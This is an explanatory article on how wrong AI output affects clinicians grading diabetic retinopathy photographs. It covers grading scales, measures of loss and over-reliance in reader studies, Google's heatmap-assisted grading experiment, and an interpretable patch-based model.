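# How Wrong AI Output Affects Readers of Diabetic Retinopathy and Other Eye Images

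## Eye image grading with AI assistance, and how to measure harm from wrong output

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes causes in the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is the most common cause of new blindness among adults aged 20 to 74 in high-income countries, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), a chapter of its yearly standards of care. People with sight-threatening disease may have no symptoms, and treatment can prevent much of the vision loss. Health services therefore regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and have trained staff grade the pictures.

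Deep-learning systems, which learn the task from large collections of graded photographs, can now do this grading too. Some work alone, while others show their answer to a clinician, who makes the final decision. When the system is wrong, a clinician who sees its answer may repeat a mistake they would have avoided without it. Reader studies measure how often this happens. In a reader study, clinicians or trained graders (the readers) judge a fixed set of images with and without AI output, and the researchers compare their answers with a reference standard, the grade or diagnosis that the study treats as correct.

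### Lesions, grades and referral

A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye. In the earliest stage of DR, it shows microaneurysms, tiny red dots where the wall of a capillary has bulged. Damaged vessels can also bleed, producing haemorrhages that look like dots or larger dark blots, and leak, leaving yellowish deposits of fat and protein called hard exudates. Cotton-wool spots are pale, fluffy patches where nerve fibres have lost their blood supply. As more of the retina runs short of blood, the veins develop an uneven, beaded outline and abnormal small vessels appear within the retina (intraretinal microvascular abnormalities). In the last stage, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed into the gel that fills the eye.

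The International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale sorts these findings into five levels. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), the older scale used in clinical trials had too many levels and rules for everyday practice, and the vast majority of physicians managing these patients did not use it. Experts agreed on this simpler scale at a workshop in April 2002, and it appeared in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003). Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, lists the lesions that define each level.

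| Level | Findings in the photograph |
|---|---|
| No DR | No signs of DR |
| Mild non-proliferative DR | Microaneurysms only |
| Moderate non-proliferative DR | Dot or blot haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton-wool spots, without signs of severe disease |
| Severe non-proliferative DR | More than twenty haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants, definite venous beading in two or more quadrants, or prominent intraretinal microvascular abnormalities in at least one; no signs of proliferative disease |
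| Proliferative DR | New vessels, or bleeding into the gel of the eye or in front of the retina |

The line between mild and moderate is less firm than it appears in the table. Cleland limits the mild level to microaneurysms, whereas the graders in a Norwegian pilot study, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, also included dot haemorrhages. The two lesions look much alike in a photograph, so an eye with a few red dots can be graded mild or moderate. National programmes also set their own grades. The English protocol, for instance, has four for retinopathy instead of five.

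That line matters because moderate disease is the usual threshold for referral. The American Diabetes Association recommends prompt referral to an ophthalmologist for moderate or worse non-proliferative DR, any proliferative DR and any diabetic macular oedema (swelling of the central retina). Singapore's screening programme uses the same threshold for retinopathy, according to *Extending the diabetic retinopathy screening intervals in Singapore*. The programme refers patients with proliferative disease within a week and those with moderate disease within three months, and it photographs everyone below the threshold again after a year. A patient whose proliferative DR is missed in such a programme could therefore wait a year to be photographed again.

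The case for the threshold depends on how quickly eyes get worse. *Impact of anti-VEGF treatment on development of proliferative diabetic retinopathy* (Moshfeghi, Khurana and colleagues, 2024) analysed the records of US retina specialists. Among eyes not injected with anti-VEGF drugs, which suppress new vessels, proliferative DR developed within four years in 7.9% of those that started with mild disease, 20.9% with moderate disease and 46.8% with severe disease. *Progression of diabetic retinopathy in a longitudinal real-world study* (Lalwani, Wykoff and colleagues, 2025) followed a healthier population in primary care. By the fifth year, 36.4% of eyes with moderate-to-severe disease had worsened by two or more steps on the detailed research scale, compared with 9.6% of all eyes. Both research teams included employees of companies that sell drugs for the disease, but in both cohorts risk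 rose steeply from the moderate level upwards.

Macular oedema can develop at any level of the scale, and a flat photograph shows it poorly. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan of the retina's layers in cross-section, shows the thickening and pockets of fluid. The Norwegian graders had neither OCT nor stereo photographs, so they used hard exudates near the centre of the macula as a proxy for oedema.

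Ophthalmologists, nurses, technicians and other trained graders all read these images. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists, 200 of them retinal specialists, for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) examined the country's national screening programme, in which ophthalmologists graded the photographs in some regions and nurses or a technician did so in others. England relies on trained graders, and its quality standard requires them to detect more than 85% of referable disease, the trade magazine Retinal Physician reported in 2026. In the United States, the American Diabetes Association accepts readings by a trained eye care professional, a reading-centre technician or one of three AI products that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised. A screening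 programme may therefore learn little about its own staff from a reader study with retina specialists.

### What the AI shows and how it can be wrong

The simplest form of assistance is a single label, such as "moderate DR" or "refer". A system can also show a probability for each grade. The algorithm in the Thai study computes a score between 0 and 1 for every level before it outputs one. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that when the highest score was below 0.7, the algorithm raised false alarms much more often than the human graders did. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell when the highest score was that low.

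Other forms of assistance mark places in the image. A heatmap colours the regions that most influenced the AI's output, which need not be the regions with disease. Some systems draw boxes around suspected lesions. A segmentation overlay colours in each structure or lesion, such as the fluid on an OCT scan. These markings can help a reader check the AI's answer, but they can also be wrong independently of it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation and the reverse.

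Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a reader or system calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it calls negative. In DR screening, "diseased" usually means referable, so an eye with mild DR counts as healthy. A positive answer on a non-referable eye is a false alarm, and a negative answer on a referable eye is a miss. On the five-level scale, the AI can also give the wrong severity, such as "severe" for an eye with moderate disease. This counts as an error in studies that score exact grades, but not in studies that score only the decision to refer, so error rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

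*Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared an algorithm with five trained graders without medical degrees and 47 general ophthalmologists in China on the same 300 fundus photographs. The readers worked separately and did not see the algorithm's answers. Five retinal specialists set the reference standard, under which 45 photographs showed referable DR. The algorithm missed one of these and wrongly flagged 19 of the other 255, for a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 92.5%. The majority answer of the ophthalmologists missed four and wrongly flagged one, for a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 99.6%.

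### Loss on wrong outputs

An adopted error occurs when a reader sees a wrong output and gives the same wrong answer. Some of these readers would have made the mistake anyway, so the number of adopted errors is not a measure of harm. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain that when a person's first judgement already matches the AI's advice, reliance cannot be inferred from the final answer. They reserve the term over-reliance for people who start with the right answer, receive wrong advice and switch.

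A study therefore needs to compare assisted reading with the same task done without help. On images that the AI got wrong, the loss, L, is readers' unassisted accuracy minus their assisted accuracy. If readers grade 70% of those images correctly alone and 50% with the AI, the loss is 20 percentage points. On images that the AI got right, the gain, G, is assisted accuracy minus unassisted accuracy.

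L is a net figure. Let *a* be the readers' unassisted accuracy on the wrongly labelled images, *p* the chance that a right answer becomes wrong once the AI output appears, and *q* the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Then

L = a·p − (1 − a)·q.

The second term is usually small but not necessarily zero, since an implausible output may prompt a reader to look again. L can never exceed *a*, because readers cannot lose correct answers that they would not have given in the first place. On images that nobody can grade correctly, L is therefore zero even for a reader who always copies the AI.

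### Why the right-wrong gap misleads

Many studies lack unassisted answers for the images in question, or do not break them down by whether the AI was right. They offer a different figure, the right-wrong gap, which is assisted accuracy where the AI was right minus assisted accuracy where it was wrong. A large gap looks like strong evidence that readers follow the AI into error. A little algebra shows what else it contains. Write U₁ for unassisted accuracy on the images that the AI got right and U₂ for unassisted accuracy on those it got wrong. Assisted accuracy is U₁ + G on the former and U₂ − L on the latter, so

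gap = (U₁ − U₂) + G + L.

The first term measures how much harder the wrongly labelled images are for people working alone, so it does not reflect the AI's influence. If the photographs a model misgrades are blurred, borderline or unusual, people will misgrade them as well, and the gap will be wide even if every reader ignores the AI. G also widens the gap, although it is a benefit.

Li and colleagues identify two photographs on which graders, ophthalmologists and the algorithm all raised false alarms, and six on which all three missed disease. The shared false alarms were eyes with microaneurysms only, at the border between mild and moderate disease. But their tables allow less overlap than this suggests. The algorithm missed only one referable eye, so all three can have missed at most one of the six. The ophthalmologists' majority answer contained only one false alarm, so it must have cleared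 at least 18 of the 19 eyes that the algorithm wrongly flagged.

The algorithm and people also erred for different reasons. Of the 18 algorithm false alarms that the researchers classified, ten were eyes with microaneurysms only and eight showed another retinal disease, such as late macular degeneration. People mostly missed referable disease instead. More than a fifth of them disagreed with the reference standard on 17 referable eyes, ten of which had macular oedema. The algorithm and people did share some errors, but these were a small part of the algorithm's mistakes in this test. The difficulty term in the gap could range from near zero to very large, depending on the model and the images, so researchers have to measure it.

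An invented example shows how much the gap and the loss can differ. The AI labels 80 of 100 images correctly and 20 wrongly. Two groups of readers see different sets of wrongly labelled images, which are hard for group A and easy for group B.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 images): correct alone | 72 | 72 |
| AI right (80 images): correct with AI | 76 | 76 |
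| AI wrong (20 images): correct alone | 9 | 18 |
| AI wrong (20 images): correct with AI | 8 | 8 |
| Right-wrong gap | 55 points | 55 points |
| Loss on wrong outputs, L | 5 points | 50 points |
| Total correct, alone and then with AI | 81, then 84 | 90, then 84 |

With AI assistance, both groups correctly grade 95% of the images the AI labelled correctly and 40% of those it labelled wrongly. A reader who saw only these results could not tell which group was harmed more, although the wrong outputs reduced the number of correct answers by one in group A and by ten in group B. In group A, the difficulty of the images accounts for 45 of the 55 percentage points between 95% and 40%.

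### Net effect and the break-even error rate

Whether assistance helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be the share of wrong outputs. Readers gain G on the share 1 − e of images where the AI is right and lose L on the rest, so the net change in accuracy is

(1 − e)G − eL.

Assistance breaks even where the two terms are equal. Setting (1 − e)G = eL and solving for *e* gives

e = G/(G + L).

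If G and L are both positive, readers do better with the AI below this error rate and worse above it. In the invented example, G is 5 points, so the break-even error rate is 5/(5 + 5), or 50%, for group A and 5/(5 + 50), or about 9%, for group B. The AI is wrong on 20% of the images, so group A does three points better with it and group B does six points worse.

A study that reports only average accuracy with and without the AI gives the net change but not G or L. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which deals with language models, notes that some researchers who study reliance examine good and bad outputs separately, while others compare only the joint result with that of people alone. An average from the second kind of study can't be applied to a system that errs more or less often than the one tested.

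The formula weighs a miss and a false alarm equally, which a screening programme would not do, because a miss can lead to loss of sight and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. A programme can instead apply the formula separately to referable eyes, to measure the effect on sensitivity, and to the remaining eyes, to measure the effect on specificity. In the photographs of Li and colleagues, the ophthalmologists' majority missed four referable eyes and the algorithm missed one, so assistance could have corrected up to four errors and introduced at most one. On the other 255 eyes, the majority made one false alarm and the algorithm made 19. Adopting just two of those 19 would have lowered specificity, even if assistance had corrected the majority's one. These figures show only what could have happened, because the ophthalmologists never saw the algorithm's answers. Individual readers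 also make more mistakes than a majority vote, so they have more to gain from assistance.

### Design choices that affect the estimate

The most important choice is where the wrong outputs come from. Researchers can run a real system on an ordinary set of images, so that errors occur at their natural rate. Readers then use the AI much as they would in practice, but a good system makes few errors to study. The algorithm of Li and colleagues was wrong about DR on 20 of 300 photographs, and an estimate of the loss when it missed DR would have been based on a single eye.

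Studies can get around this by including real AI errors more often than they occur in practice (oversampled errors). This gives a steadier estimate of L, and the net-effect formula can then adjust the result to a realistic error rate. For example, with an invented gain of 5 points and loss of 20, accuracy falls by 1.25 points when a quarter of the outputs are wrong and rises by 3.75 points when one in twenty is. This adjustment assumes that G and L don't change with the error rate, but they may. Readers who see a wrong output every few images may become wary and resist more of the wrong outputs, or they may stop trusting the right ones. The pattern of errors may matter as well as their number. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 lay participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue. When the AI had been trained on data with too many dengue cases, its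 errors leaned towards one disease, and participants became worse at judging when to rely on it.

Fabricated errors, which researchers write themselves and present as AI output, give the most control. Researchers can show the same photograph with a right label to some readers and a wrong one to others. Image difficulty is then identical for both groups, so the term U₁ − U₂ drops out and the right-wrong gap measures only G + L. But a researcher may attach a wrong label to an image that no actual system would misgrade. Readers may find such an error easy to reject or, if they trust the system, could lose an unusually large amount of accuracy. Raees and Papangelis found that seven of the 22 experiments they reviewed used a simulated AI, and they warn that people may behave differently with a real one.

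Every estimate of L also needs an unassisted comparison, either on the same images or on matched ones. If readers grade the same images twice, image difficulty is the same in both conditions, but readers may remember the images, so studies usually leave some weeks between sessions. Using different images with and without the AI avoids the memory problem, but the estimate then depends on how well the sets are matched, particularly among the images the AI labels wrongly. Two sets can be equally hard on average while the AI's errors fall on easy images in one and hard ones in the other.

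The order of events within each image can also affect how much harm a study measures. In an answer-first design, the reader commits to a grade, sees the AI output and may then revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design at least in part, because it shows directly who switched from right to wrong. Four used a concurrent design, in which the advice is on the screen from the start. Answer-first designs may understate the harm in a clinic where the AI's grade appears with the photograph, since readers who have already written down an answer have a reason to defend it. When a study compares whole sessions instead, practice and fatigue can bias the comparison unless the researchers vary the order of conditions between readers.

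Finally, readers respond to what they believe about the system. Researchers may disclose its measured accuracy, warn that some outputs are wrong, or leave readers to find out. von Felten and colleagues cite work in which a good first impression of an AI increased over-reliance. If readers are told that a system is highly accurate but it is wrong on every fourth image, the wrong outputs may harm their grading more than if they had been given an honest description. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people who lack expertise rely more heavily on AI advice as tasks become more complex, but 20 of the experiments they reviewed recruited novices, so that evidence may not apply to ophthalmologists or optometrists.

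## Errors at their natural rate: Google's diabetic retinopathy experiment

In an early experiment at Google, ophthalmologists graded ordinary screening photographs with help from a working model, whose errors occurred at their natural rate. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) reported that the doctors found more referable diabetic retinopathy (DR) when they saw the model's grades, with little change in false referrals. When they also saw a heatmap, they became less accurate on patients without DR. These results average over all the photographs, most of which the model probably graded correctly, so they give only the net effect of assistance.

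### Readers, photographs and conditions

The ten readers were five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow. They graded 1,796 fundus photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes on the five-level international scale. The photographs came from EyePACS, a tele-ophthalmology provider, and 70% showed no diabetic retinopathy, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms*, which interviewed Ehsan Rahimy, a co-author of the study and consultant to Google. A panel of retina specialists supplied the reference grades.

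The experiment had three conditions. In the unassisted condition, readers saw only the photograph. In the grades-only condition, they also saw a histogram of the model's scores, with one bar for each grade. The third condition added a heatmap. Readers could switch the assistance on and off, according to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, so the experiment measured the effect of having it available.

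Each reader saw each photograph in only one condition, so the assisted and unassisted answers for a given photograph came from different doctors, about three per condition. This kept readers from being influenced by their memory of an earlier answer, and using the same photographs in all three conditions kept image difficulty equal. However, researchers can only compare accuracy between groups and cannot observe an individual doctor giving up a right answer after seeing a wrong output.

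### The model and its errors

Sayres and Krause (2018) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* that the model came from an earlier Google study. In that study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained ten neural networks on more than 1.6 million photographs and combined their predictions. They then tested the combined model on 1,813 gradable photographs, also from EyePACS clinics. The reader experiment used different photographs, but these results give the best indication of the kinds of errors its readers would have met.

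In that test, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse DR, and the model missed six of them. It wrongly flagged 123 of the other 1,603. Three ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs without help tended to miss disease rather than wrongly flag it.

| Detecting moderate or worse DR | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| Three ophthalmologists, individually | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |

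Krause and colleagues deliberately made the model lean towards false alarms. To turn its five scores into one grade, they checked whether the score for proliferative DR exceeded a set threshold, then did the same for severe, moderate and mild disease. They set the thresholds low enough to catch nearly all disease, so an eye could be labelled "moderate" even if its score for "no DR" was higher. On the five-level scale, the model's grade differed from the reference grade on 257 photographs and was too severe on 238 of them.

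Without the model, the doctors missed about a quarter of referable eyes. The model missed only 3%, but it raised false alarms several times as often as they did. If the doctors had copied the model's thresholded grades, their sensitivity would have risen by far more than it did, and their specificity would have fallen by several points.

The model, which used a network design called Inception-v4, was published in the journal *Ophthalmology* in 2018, and stronger ones have followed. *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) reports that a new method outperformed a range of others on a different set of photographs, including Inception-v3, the design that preceded Google's. Google's later system is harder to compare with the 2018 model. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues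 (2025) measured its sensitivity at 97.0% and its specificity at 96.4% for severe or worse DR, among 4,537 patients sampled from routine screening. At the same threshold, the older model's test results from Krause and colleagues work out at 97.0% and 97.4%. The later system therefore performed about as well in routine use as the older one did on a test set. With a better model, readers would see wrong outputs less often, but they might still respond to them in the same way.

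### How the heatmaps worked

The heatmaps used integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It divides a model's score for an image among the image's pixels. The calculation starts from a baseline image that carries no information, usually an all-black one, and moves in small steps from there to the real photograph. At every step it finds each pixel's gradient, which is how fast the score changes when that pixel alone changes. A pixel's contribution is its average gradient along the way multiplied by the difference between its final value and its baseline value. In symbols,

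IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the black image, F is the model's score and i is the pixel. As α goes from 0 to 1, the image goes from black to the full photograph. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

The method averages the gradient over many steps because a score can level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient at that point is zero, so a method that used only that gradient would give the input no credit for the score. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. Similarly, once a photograph of a badly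 diseased eye shows enough haemorrhages, one more or less may barely change the score, even though the haemorrhages are the reason it is high.

The contributions always add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to an earlier Google network for DR. In their example, the contributions fell on a few small spots that looked like lesions. The edges of these spots counted towards the predicted grade and the interiors counted against it, which suggests that the network was responding to boundaries.

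Heatmaps do not always pick out lesions so neatly. In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (2020), Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods, including integrated gradients, on three networks. They divided each photograph into 100 squares and checked how many of the 15 squares with the strongest heatmap signal were also among the 15 where specialists had marked the most disease. Average overlap ranged from 21% to 51%, depending on the network and method. In one photograph, the heatmap missed a large bleed. Google's network was not among the three, so these figures show how unreliable such heatmaps can be but do not measure the reliability of those in the reader experiment.

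A heatmap doesn't necessarily show a reader that the grade is wrong, either. *ReLaX* (2021), which deals with OCT scans, points out that heatmaps in earlier work looked much the same for correct and incorrect classifications. In one study it discusses, the heatmap highlighted the right area even when the model's diagnosis was wrong. An ophthalmologist who checked only whether the coloured region was plausible would have accepted the wrong diagnoses along with the correct ones.

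### More disease found, and slightly more false referrals

On average, readers detected 79.4% of cases of moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy unassisted, 87.5% with grades only, and 88.7% with grades plus a heatmap. Specificity fell slightly, from 96.6% unassisted to 96.1% with grades only and 95.5% with grades plus a heatmap.

These percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of patients. In Krause and colleagues' test set, 11.6% of photographs showed moderate or worse DR. At that prevalence, with one photograph per patient, 116 of every 1,000 patients would have referable disease and 884 would not.

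| Condition | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | Referable cases found per 1,000 patients | Cases missed | False referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 92.1 | 23.9 | 30.1 |
| Grades only | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 101.5 | 14.5 | 34.5 |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) | 102.9 | 13.1 | 39.8 |

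With the histogram, readers found 9.4 more cases and made 4.4 more false referrals per 1,000 patients than without assistance. When they also had the heatmap, the increases were 10.8 and 9.7. The histogram's trade-off looks favourable for a screening programme, since a missed case does more harm than a false referral. The heatmap's is less attractive, as it added 1.4 cases and 5.3 false referrals. However, the confidence intervals for the two assisted conditions overlap so much that chance could account for either difference.

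Prevalence affects these numbers. In the reader experiment, 30% of eyes had some DR, compared with 18.5% in the test set. A second set of photographs from Krause and colleagues is closer to the experiment, with 32% showing some DR and 19% showing moderate or worse disease. At a prevalence of 19%, readers with the histogram would find about 15 more cases per 1,000 patients and make four more false referrals. With the histogram and heatmap, they would find about 18 more cases and make nine more false referrals.

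Sayres and colleagues say sensitivity rose without a corresponding drop in specificity. That is fair for the grades-only condition, where specificity fell by half a percentage point. With heatmaps, it fell by 1.1 points. Because most people in screening have no referable disease, even a drop of that size produces nearly as many extra false referrals as extra cases found.

The confidence interval for sensitivity narrowed from 14 points when readers had no help to five when they saw only the model's grades. This is consistent with readers performing more alike, with the weakest improving most. Rahimy told Modern Retina that, with assistance, general ophthalmologists rose to about the model's level of accuracy, while retina specialists exceeded it. Readers also reported more confidence in their grades with assistance and took longer over each photograph.

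The researchers also scored readers on choosing the exact grade. The histogram alone improved accuracy (P < 0.001). The histogram and heatmap together improved it for patients with DR (P < 0.001) but reduced it for patients without DR (P = 0.006). For most cases, the heatmap gave no further improvement over the histogram alone.

An earlier analysis of the experiment, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), suggests where heatmaps might help. It covered nine readers and 1,804 images, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the final ones. Heatmaps gave an additional benefit in diseased eyes where the model was uncertain, in photographs of poor quality and in proliferative disease with signs that readers often missed, such as old laser scars. Readers gave the exact grade for 47.5% of diseased eyes without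 help and 61.5% with both forms of assistance. The model alone reached 57.5%, so assisted readers must have correctly graded some eyes that the model got wrong.

### Overcalling in healthy eyes

Van Craenendonck and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy on healthy eyes as overcalling, meaning that readers shown a heatmap sometimes reported disease in an eye that had none. The mathematics of integrated gradients may explain why.

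A heatmap of this type will not normally be blank. The contributions must add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the black image's score, and the black image's score is close to zero. Suppose the heatmap shows contributions to a disease score, and this score is 0.04 for a healthy eye. A speck of dust on the lens might contribute 0.05, a bend in a vessel 0.03 and the rest of the retina −0.04. If the software scales the colours so that the strongest pixel in each image is brightest, the speck will look as bright as a haemorrhage that contributes 0.5 in a diseased eye. If the heatmap instead shows contributions to the score for "no DR", it will colour the normal tissue that supported a healthy grade. In either case the reader sees highlighted patches, and it is natural to take them for lesions in a system for finding disease.

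Readers are prone to this mistake even without a heatmap. Krause and colleagues reviewed 193 photographs on which the majority grade of three ophthalmologists differed from the reference grade. In 39 of them, the disagreement was about whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact such as dust, and the ophthalmologists' grade was higher in 33 of those. If a speck already looks like a microaneurysm, a patch of heatmap colour over it could be enough to make a reader grade it as one.

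This harm can occur even when the AI's grade is right, because the heatmap can draw the reader towards disease while the model correctly gives "no DR" its highest score. In the net-effect formula, this reduces the gain, G, on images that the AI got right, so a study of only wrong outputs would miss it. Overcalling does not always lead to a referral, since a healthy eye graded "mild" stays below the referral threshold. Accuracy in healthy eyes can therefore fall by more than specificity does.

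Van Craenendonck and colleagues report that the overcalling diminished as readers learned to use the heatmaps. Grading time also decreased during the experiment, most sharply in the heatmap condition. The published specificity of 95.5% therefore averages readers' earlier and later results with heatmaps. Specificity may be lower for readers grading their first batch of photographs with heatmaps and higher for those who have used them for months. A programme with high staff turnover would see more of the early overcalling.

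One remedy is to hide the heatmap when the model finds no disease. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a screening system that also uses integrated gradients but shows heatmaps only for positive predictions, because they can make graders more accurate and confident but slower. This should prevent overcalling when the model correctly finds no disease. It doesn't help with false alarms, where the reader sees a wrong positive grade and a heatmap that seems to support it.

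### Two photographs from Google

Sayres and Krause published two photographs from the experiment, along with the doctors' answers. The reference grade for the first was proliferative DR. Two of the three doctors who graded it without help missed the sight-threatening disease. The model detected it, and so did all three doctors who saw its scores.

The second photograph is more informative about the effect of wrong output. The reference grade was moderate DR, but the model gave its highest score to no DR and smaller scores to mild and moderate disease. Without assistance, two of three ophthalmologists also graded the eye as having no DR. Yet all three doctors who saw the histogram of the model's scores correctly answered "moderate". Sayres and Krause suggest that the smaller score for moderate disease may have prompted the doctors to examine the photograph more carefully.

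Accuracy on this photograph rose from one in three to three in three even though the model's top grade was wrong, so the loss on wrong outputs was negative. A histogram can help in a case like this, where a single label, here "no DR", would have given readers no hint of moderate disease.

This one photograph is weak evidence that this happens often. If an unaided doctor has a one-in-three chance of grading such an eye correctly, three of them will all do so by luck once in 27 times, and Google picked this photograph from nearly 1,800. The experiment also had no condition in which readers saw a single label, so it cannot show how much of any improvement came from displaying the full histogram.

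It is also unclear whether the model as Krause and colleagues set it up would have missed this eye. Under their thresholds, a modest score for moderate disease could have been enough for the label "moderate", even if the score for no DR was higher. Readers of a histogram have to turn the five scores into a grade themselves, and those who assume the tallest bar is the answer will require stronger evidence of disease than the developers did.

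### Why the averages cannot give the loss

The published averages cannot show how much accuracy readers lost when the model was wrong, because very different responses to its errors would produce the same averages. The effect on specificity is an example, assuming the model raised false alarms as often in the reader experiment as in the test by Krause and colleagues.

At that rate, the model wrongly flags 77 of every 1,000 patients without referable disease. Unassisted readers wrongly refer 34 of the 1,000, and readers shown only the model's grades wrongly refer 39. If the model's correct outputs had no effect on readers, the five additional false referrals must all be among the 77, and the loss on false alarms is 5/77, or about 6 percentage points. But if the 34 patients wrongly referred by unassisted readers were all ones the model correctly cleared, and its output persuaded readers to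 clear every one of them, then all 39 false referrals in the assisted condition would be adopted errors. The loss would be 39/77, or 51 points. Specificity falls from 96.6% to 96.1% in both cases, but in the second, readers follow about half of the model's false alarms.

The true figure is probably between these two. Even at the higher one, readers would have rejected about half of the false alarms, so they were not simply copying the model.

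The averages are more informative about missed disease. In the earlier test, the model missed 2.9% of referable eyes, or about three of the 116 in 1,000 patients. Readers shown only the model's grades missed 14.5. If the model missed as few in the reader experiment, it would have flagged at least 11 of those 14.5 eyes at its own thresholds, so adopting its misses could explain only a small part of what these readers overlooked. In most cases the model had detected the disease, but readers either rejected the detection or did not recognise it from the histogram. A programme using this model would have found more disease by getting readers to act on its correct warnings than by protecting them from its misses.

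A miss by the model may still make readers less accurate when it occurs. To find out, researchers would need to compare assisted and unassisted answers on the missed eyes alone, and there would have been few of them. At the miss rate in the test by Krause and colleagues, 1,796 photographs would include between six and ten misses, depending on prevalence. With ten readers divided among three conditions, that is about 20 to 33 readings per condition. Even if every reading were independent, the estimated loss of accuracy would have a margin of error of roughly 24 to 31 percentage points. False alarms would be much easier to study, because there would be more than 110 of those photographs, giving nearly 400 readings per condition.

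## Oversampled errors: early diabetic retinopathy with a quarter of outputs wrong

Google's experiment left errors at their natural rate, so it contained too few misses to show how readers respond to one. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead selected photographs so that their model was wrong on exactly a quarter of them. Six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic retinopathy (DR) with and without the model's help, and were much more accurate with it. The researchers detected no change in accuracy on the photographs that the model got wrong, and concluded that its errors had not harmed the doctors' decisions. But each condition had only 15 such photographs, so a sizeable loss of accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

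### A network that scores small patches

The model is a sparse BagNet, a design introduced in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (Djoumessi Donteu, Ilanchezian and colleagues, 2024). It scores small pieces of a photograph separately and then averages the scores. An ordinary deep network, by contrast, can combine details from anywhere in the photograph, which makes its answer hard to trace to particular lesions.

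The software first crops the photograph to 512 by 512 pixels. The network treats this as a grid of overlapping patches, each 33 pixels wide and starting 8 pixels after the last, which comes to about 60 rows of 60. It gives every patch a score for evidence of DR, using only the pixels inside that patch, and another for evidence of no DR. The scores for each answer form a coarse map of the retina, called an evidence map. Averaging a map gives a single number,

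z_c = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aᶜᵢⱼ,

where Aᶜᵢⱼ is the score for answer c of the patch in row i and column j, and N is the number of patches. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the two averages into a probability:

P(DR) = exp(z_DR) / [exp(z_DR) + exp(z_no DR)].

The word "sparse" refers to a penalty that the researchers added during training. The procedure minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |Aᶜᵢⱼ|,

so any score other than zero has a cost, which is worth paying only if the score improves the prediction. Most of the map therefore stays close to zero, and the evidence gathers in a few spots. A larger λ gives a cleaner map but eventually makes the predictions worse.

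Finally, the software draws patch-sized boxes around up to 12 of the highest-scoring spots for DR. The boxes all look alike, so a reader cannot tell strong evidence from weak. Some boxes mark spots whose scores are too low to show in the evidence map's colours.

Heatmaps such as the integrated gradients in Google's experiment are calculated after an ordinary network has made its prediction. A sparse BagNet produces its evidence map as a step in making the prediction, and changing any patch's score changes the average. A box therefore reliably shows where part of the score came from, but the spot it marks may still be harmless.

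Three ophthalmologists outlined the lesions in 65 photographs of eyes with mild or moderate DR to check what the boxes marked. Djoumessi and colleagues then calculated localisation precision, the share of boxes that contained an outlined lesion. It was 0.941 for the sparse BagNet and 0.656 for boxes derived from guided backpropagation, a heatmap method applied to a standard network. The difference was larger in photographs from other sources, such as a Chinese collection where the figures were 0.965 and 0.249. The sparse BagNet's precision was lower in mild disease, at 0.783, so about one box in five contained no outlined lesion. These figures do not cover boxes on healthy eyes, where every box is misleading if the reference grade is right.

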